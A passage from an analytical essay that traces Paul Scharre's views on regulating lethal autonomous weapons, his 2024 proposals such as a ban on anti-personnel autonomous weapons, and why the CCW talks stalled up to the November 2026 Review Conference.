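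Russell, Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark replied point by point. Scharre answered in IEEE Spectrum's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) that people could agree on what was technologically feasible and still disagree about how politics and institutions would respond. He also cited recent attacks that did not entirely support his case. In the previous few weeks, armed groups had sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged tanker, and he expected more such attacks. They were coordinated, though far smaller than the massacres in the film.

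The technology has since moved closer to what the film showed. Choussat (2026) argues that fist-sized airframes and the ability to track people are already on the front lines, and that defences against drones have serious limits. This doesn't show that terrorists will get military swarms, and Scharre's doubts about that still seem reasonable.

### Five measures in 2024

Scharre later took mass killing by states more seriously. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, published in Foreign Affairs, Scharre (2024) warned that a state indifferent to civilian deaths could use hordes of autonomous weapons to kill thousands of people at a time, which is close to Russell's argument about scale. Scharre still thought a total ban was unrealistic because the weapons were too useful to give up. He instead proposed five measures that states could pursue together or separately.

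| Measure | What it would involve | Earlier version in Geneva |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum human involvement | A person must know enough about the target, weapon, environment and context to judge that an attack is lawful | The tests in CNAS's 2016 statement |
| Ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons | No autonomous weapons that target people; those that target vehicles or equipment stay legal | None in the CNAS statements or his 2017 remarks |
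| Shared testing practices | The United States tells other countries how it tests military AI | The US delegation's account of its own testing rules |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Nuclear powers promise to keep people in control of their use | None in the CNAS statements or his 2017 remarks |
| Rules of the road for drones | States agree how autonomous drones should behave near other forces | His general call for "rules of the road" in 2014 and 2015 |

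The standard for human involvement is largely the one from 2016, but it sets more specific limits on the area in which a weapon operates, the time it has and the targets it may attack. Scharre did not repeat the requirement that people be able to stop an attack. He may have thought that limits set in advance were more reliable, since they still work when an enemy jams the radio link. States could adopt the standard as binding law or as a political declaration. He acknowledged that it would legitimise any autonomous weapon that complied, which had worried Gubrud in 2015.

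On nuclear weapons, Scharre was most concerned about Russia. It still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that, once activated, looks for signs of a nuclear attack. If it detects one and Russia's leaders don't respond, it passes the authority to launch to a relatively junior officer in a bunker. Britain and the United States committed to human control in 2022, and Scharre wanted them to persuade the other nuclear powers to do the same. In 2024 he wrote that China had not adopted such a policy. By the time of his 80,000 Hours interview, probably in late 2025, the American and Chinese presidents had agreed on the principle, and he hoped Russia would join them.

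He admitted in the interview that such a promise is hard to verify, because software is harder to inspect than missile silos are to count. But he thought it was worth having, since the United States would not want to automate a nuclear launch even if a rival did. This reasoning doesn't apply to weapons that a military strongly wants.

The rules for drones are meant for confrontations in peacetime. Scharre modelled them on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. In March 2023 a Russian fighter interfered with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone crashed. People were flying it remotely, so they could decide how to respond. An autonomous drone would have followed its program, which might have included firing on the fighter. Scharre said in the interview that he didn't expect such rules to hold in wartime, so they might help prevent a flash war but would not stop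 one that had started. He still wanted "human circuit breakers" for that.

### Banning only the weapons that target people

The partial ban was the most important new proposal. Scharre argued in 2024 that many fighters don't wear uniforms, and that an algorithm would struggle to tell a combatant with a rifle from a farmer protecting his land, or to tell whether a soldier is really surrendering. He thought the potential harm from such weapons far exceeded their military value.

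In the interview, Scharre reconciled this with CNAS's 2015 example of the rifle and the rake. He expected AI to become better than people at seeing what someone is holding, but judging whether that person is an enemy is much harder because it depends on context. In some places civilians carry rifles to protect themselves from thieves, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb.

The argument still relies on what algorithms can't do well, and CNAS had told delegates in 2016 that this was a poor basis for a ban. Scharre makes a better argument in the interview. If an autonomous weapon attacks a tank, the crew can climb out and run, but "you can't stop being a person". Someone whom the weapon targets by mistake, or who wants to surrender, has no comparable way to stop being a target. Better recognition would reduce mistakes, but anyone the weapon still misidentified would have the same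 problem.

The partial ban also meets the criteria he gave in *Time* better than a total ban does. People find weapons that hunt humans more disturbing than weapons that hunt radars, and he thought militaries needed the anti-personnel kind less. A swarm attacking air defences under heavy jamming may have to be autonomous, but people move slowly enough for an operator to approve each shot. He conceded that the war in Ukraine weakens this last point, because jamming is common there and both sides use drones against individual soldiers. He also noted that countries now view landmines quite differently than they did in the 1990s, and that anyone who wants to deny Ukraine a useful weapon needs a very strong case.

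The line between people and objects has a further problem, because a weapon that targets tanks also kills the people inside them. Anyone who objects to machines making life-and-death decisions has little reason to make an exception for those deaths. The ban makes more sense as a way to protect civilians and soldiers who are trying to surrender.

Scharre had urged states to act before the use of such weapons became widespread, but that may already be difficult. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes a swarm of ten autonomous drones that killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut in about 2024. A Ukrainian drone maker said of the weapon, "we just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. Such a swarm would satisfy a limit on area but break a ban on weapons that target people. It would probably also fail the information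 test, unless the operators knew who was there.

Scharre doesn't seem to have changed his position in 2026. CNAS's *UN, Red Cross Call for Rules on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes a CNN interview that August in which he discussed how states could prevent the worst outcomes. The partial ban also has support from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Türk called for binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people "whether by design or in practice". This wording goes further than Scharre's, since it could also cover a weapon that aims at vehicles but regularly hits people. Türk would also prohibit any system that people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

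## Why does Scharre think the talks stalled, and is he right?

Scharre explained the lack of progress differently in two articles. In November 2017 he mostly blamed the process, in which states met rarely, shared no definition and could each block a decision. By February 2024 he gave more weight to what governments wanted, above all the Russian and US governments.

### What he blamed in 2017

Scharre's earlier article, *We're Losing Our Chance to Regulate Killer Robots*, appeared in Defense One in 2017, on the second day of the GGE's first session. He wrote that states were in their fourth year of debate but had achieved little and still lacked a working definition of an autonomous weapon, while the technology was "racing forward". Since April 2016, states had held no substantive meetings on the subject and had only decided to make the talks more formal.

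He also thought a binding treaty was "almost inconceivable" because nineteen nations supported a ban and any one of the other 105 could veto it. The number that would do so may be lower, since a state that hasn't endorsed a ban won't necessarily block one.

Scharre's colleagues had encountered the problem of definitions in April 2015, when Sayler heard delegations use "LAWS" in three senses. Some thought many existing drones qualified. Others counted only systems that select and engage targets autonomously, which is close to Scharre's own definition. Still others meant adaptive, learning machines with human-level cognition.

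Depending on the definition, a ban could ground aircraft that militaries were already flying or prohibit only machines that nobody knew how to build. The confusion also let states deny that there was anything to regulate yet. Wareham names 16 states that said in April 2016 that LAWS did not exist. They included Israel, even though it makes the Harpy, which is fully autonomous by Scharre's definition.

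The lack of a definition was also a reason to go slowly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *From killer robots to incendiary weapons*, an account of the preparations for the 2016 Review Conference, the US delegation thought it premature to set up a formal GGE. The Russian delegation also urged caution, noting that LAWS had no standard definition.

### What he blamed in 2024

In his Foreign Affairs article, Scharre still called the need for every government's support "a recipe for dysfunction", but he now named Russia and the United States as the governments that mattered most. Both had "staunchly opposed" a treaty banning autonomous weapons, arguing that the existing laws of war were sufficient. He called their opposition fatal because a ban would be "meaningless" without the major military powers.

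Autonomous weapons were not yet fully developed, so nobody knew how much harm they would do or how useful they would be. Scharre thought this uncertainty also made governments reluctant to give up something that might prove valuable. He thought the debate had become stuck, too, on a misleading choice between a ban on all autonomous weapons and no restrictions at all.

He no longer listed the lack of a definition as a cause. States had not yet agreed on one, but they soon came much closer.

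### How far states settled the definition

In 2023 the parties told the GGE to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The elements were to be building blocks for a later text, which might or might not be binding.

By December 2025 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts had provisionally agreed on most of a description of LAWS. Its *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a LAWS as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if an operator has set the target's parameters. One phrase about the scope of the description was still in square brackets, which usually means delegations haven't agreed on it.

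The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The clearest account of the later decisions is Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *No Agreement to Start Negotiating Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a Japanese article based on the UN documents. It reports that the final description excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out decide the specific targets and timing.

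In the closing hours of the session, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates how to read this description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said the test was what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. If people choose a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified, the attack falls outside the description. If they choose only a category of target and the system finds the members, the system is a LAWS.

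The middle of the three meanings from 2015 prevailed. The description would cover the Harpy and presumably exclude a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft, as Scharre's scheme does.

Even so, this is a working description, and states can still change their minds. Turkey accepted the elements on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations, and repeated its position that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. States probably found it easier to agree on what a LAWS is because no prohibition depended on the answer.

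### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 with rival proposals for what the GGE should do next.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a protocol, with three sessions in 2027 and a draft due the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Their proposal named no specific prohibitions and would have built on the elements agreed in September. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on the subject, then suggested a slower timetable (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

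In a working paper of 4 November, the US delegation argued for a non-binding document. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the delegation said states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

| Proposal or decision | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
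|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the campaign now calls itself, counted over 70 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Of these, 66 were parties to the CCW, just over half of its membership. Midway through the conference, the campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a binding instrument higher, at 98 states.

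At a preparatory meeting in September, the Russian delegation had already said that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The Austrian delegation replied that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle anything.

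The Russian delegation objected to the agenda on the first day of the conference and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reports by NPR and Politico. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations negotiated informally to get around the veto. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and the United States also resisted binding rules. Some of the treaty's supporters softened their demands in the final hours for fear of leaving with nothing. Negotiators announced a deal at 4:30 on the morning of 21 November.

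### What the new mandate requires

The decision requires the GGE to work by consensus to "elaborate" an instrument without prejudging its nature. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The instrument is to set out the IHL principles and requirements that apply to LAWS and how states should implement them. The group will also consider whether states need to codify and develop the law, and its 2028 report must recommend a legal form for the instrument.

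Reports differ on whether the decision mentions a legally binding instrument. Stanciuc relays Politico's statement that it doesn't. But Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that the recommendation must cover whether states should adopt the result as a binding protocol. The Japanese account is more reliable on this point because it quotes the version the UN posted as adopted. A binding protocol is therefore still possible, though nobody has promised one.

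This goes further than the 2023 mandate because the group now has to write the instrument itself, not just its elements. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". Both descriptions are fair, since the group has a more useful task than before, but any state that dislikes the result in 2028 can block it again.

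### Which of his causes does the outcome support?

What happened at the conference supports Scharre most strongly on the veto and on American and Russian opposition. The consensus rule alone can't explain the deadlock, because states working under it still banned blinding lasers in 1995 and agreed on the elements in September 2026. The rule leads to deadlock only when a state objects strongly enough to use its veto, as the Russian delegation did in November.

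But his focus on two countries is a little narrow. If the EU diplomats were right, several American allies would also have resisted a binding mandate, perhaps more quietly. These allies may not have needed to block anything themselves while Russia was doing it.

The missing definition looks much less important than it did in 2017. States agreed on a working description in September, but eleven weeks later they still couldn't agree to negotiate. Russia is the clearest example. In 2016 its delegation cited the lack of a definition as a reason for caution. Ten years later it welcomed the report that contained one, but told the same meeting that its position on regulation was unchanged. The lack of a definition was probably never the main obstacle for the states most opposed to a treaty. It may still have delayed the others by years, because they had to work out what they were regulating before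 they could write rules for it.

Scharre was right that technology moved faster than diplomacy, and the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said almost the same thing in November 2026. But the speed of technology explains why delay is dangerous better than it explains why the talks were slow. The GGE had 30 days of formal meetings in the three years to September 2026. States could have given it more time. The seven had asked for 25 days in a single year, but the states settled on ten a year, the number in the American proposal.

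Uncertainty about the weapons explains the early years of the talks fairly well, when many delegations believed that LAWS did not exist. It only partly explains 2026. The United States still relied on uncertainty about harm when it argued that nobody had shown a need for new limits. But governments seem to have become more confident of the weapons' military value. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, and the Russian delegation spoke in September of the weapons' large advantages. Scharre implied that states hesitated partly because they didn't know what they would be giving up. The most powerful states seem less willing to give up the weapons now that they know more about them.

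Scharre's weakest explanation is that the talks were stuck on a false choice between a total ban and no rules. Many supporters of a treaty already favored something in between before he wrote. Human Rights Watch (2021) proposed prohibiting weapons that lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people, while regulating the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several groups of states had similar plans. By 2026 the main dispute was over whether any rules should be legally binding, which could block a moderate rule as easily as a total ban.

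In the September elements, states agreed to limit the types of targets and the duration and area of an operation, and to make it possible to deactivate a weapon where feasible. This is close to the minimum human involvement that Scharre had proposed. But according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the ICRC complained that the GGE had only confirmed general principles of IHL and had not agreed on what to prohibit. A ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text. The Austrian delegation said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

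### Could states make a treaty without the major powers?

Supporters of a ban could avoid the veto by negotiating outside the CCW, as states have done twice before. Wareham recounts that the CCW's First Review Conference produced only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, and Canada then launched the talks that led to the Mine Ban Treaty a year later. After the Third Review Conference failed to deal with cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started the process that produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

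Human Rights Watch argued that such a treaty can still influence countries outside it. It reported in 2021 that the United States had launched only one cluster munition strike since states adopted the 2008 convention, which by then had 110 parties. If treaties do have this influence, Scharre was wrong to call a ban without the major powers meaningless. He seems to have partly accepted the point, because the same 2024 article lists cluster munitions among the weapons governments have had relative success in banning, but he did not explain how the two claims fit together.

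Scharre's best answer is his older argument about military value. A military can often replace a cluster bomb with another weapon, but it may have no good substitute for a drone that keeps working under jamming. States outside a treaty on autonomous weapons would have a stronger reason to ignore it, and states inside would worry more about falling behind. The record on cluster munitions since 2021 gives this argument some support. The United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2023, which suggests the restraint Human Rights Watch described was weaker when a large war made the weapons useful.

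Nihon Jiji Shimbun raises the same difficulty from Japan's point of view. A protocol binds only the states that join it, so Japan could accept limits on its weapons while its neighbours China, North Korea and Russia accepted none.

The value of a partial treaty depends on its purpose. It could do little to prevent a flash war, since the countries most likely to start one would not have joined. But "meaningless" is too strong for a treaty meant to protect civilians, which could restrain the many states that joined and make the weapons less acceptable for others to use.

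The supporters have stayed with the CCW so far. Human Rights Watch urged states in 2021 to negotiate elsewhere if the CCW failed to agree on a mandate, but in 2026 the seven states were still asking the CCW for one. The 2026 result was less clear than the failures of 1996 and 2006, so supporters have a reason to wait until 2028.

### The General Assembly and the American declaration

The UN General Assembly is another way around the veto, because it decides by majority. In 2024 Scharre noted that its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, had voted the previous November to ask the secretary-general for a report on autonomous weapons. Advocates of a ban hoped this would lead to a mandate for a treaty.

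It has not done so yet. On 29 October 2026 the committee approved a resolution by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, but the text called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations. That returned the problem to a forum where any party can block a decision. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The vote shows how isolated the open opponents are. It also supports Scharre's view that a majority can't easily solve the problem, because Russia and the United States have some of the world's most powerful militaries.

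The United States had started a separate effort in late 2023, a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI. More than 40 countries endorsed it at first, and more than 50 had by February 2024. Scharre approved of its guidelines, such as adequate testing to prevent accidents, but thought it lacked meaningful limits on the most dangerous weapons. For example, it does not rule out autonomous weapons that target people. In 2026 the US delegation also favored voluntary guidelines at the CCW. Such guidelines are quick to agree on and can include countries that would never sign a treaty, but a government can abandon them as soon as they become inconvenient.

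Scharre wanted states to consider all of these forums, along with the Security Council and direct talks between the United States and China. That is sensible if different limits suit different groups of countries, but it doesn't tell supporters of a treaty when to stop waiting for the CCW.

### Patience in 2015, urgency later

Scharre's complaints about slowness are awkward for him, because CNAS had earlier advised states to take their time. On the last day of the 2015 meeting, CNAS told delegates that international discussions were still at an early stage and that it was "critical to avoid rushing to judgment". By November 2017 Scharre was warning that states were losing their chance to regulate the weapons, and in 2024 he wrote that the window was "closing fast".

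There is little evidence that Scharre helped to cause the delay he later regretted. CNAS had no vote, and it had asked states to continue the talks. Only 14 states supported a ban even a year later, and the US delegation then thought that a formal group of experts was premature. A more impatient statement from a think tank would probably not have changed those positions.

His positions are also more consistent than they first appear. In 2015 CNAS warned against judging weapons that delegates could not yet describe, and in 2024 Scharre still opposed a total ban. By then he was calling more urgently for narrower limits, after further technical progress and a war in which companies claimed to have fielded autonomous drones.

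The advice is easier to criticise. Caution suited governments that wanted no rules, and the Russian delegation's argument in 2016 was similar to the one CNAS had made the year before. Wareham warned at the time against a "long, drawn-out process that achieves a weak or no result", a fairly accurate description of the following decade. By Scharre's criteria in *Time*, waiting was likely to make agreement harder, because more militaries would come to rely on the weapons. CNAS did not say how long states should wait or which limits they could adopt in the meantime. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have been a good candidate in 2015, when few if any militaries depended on them.
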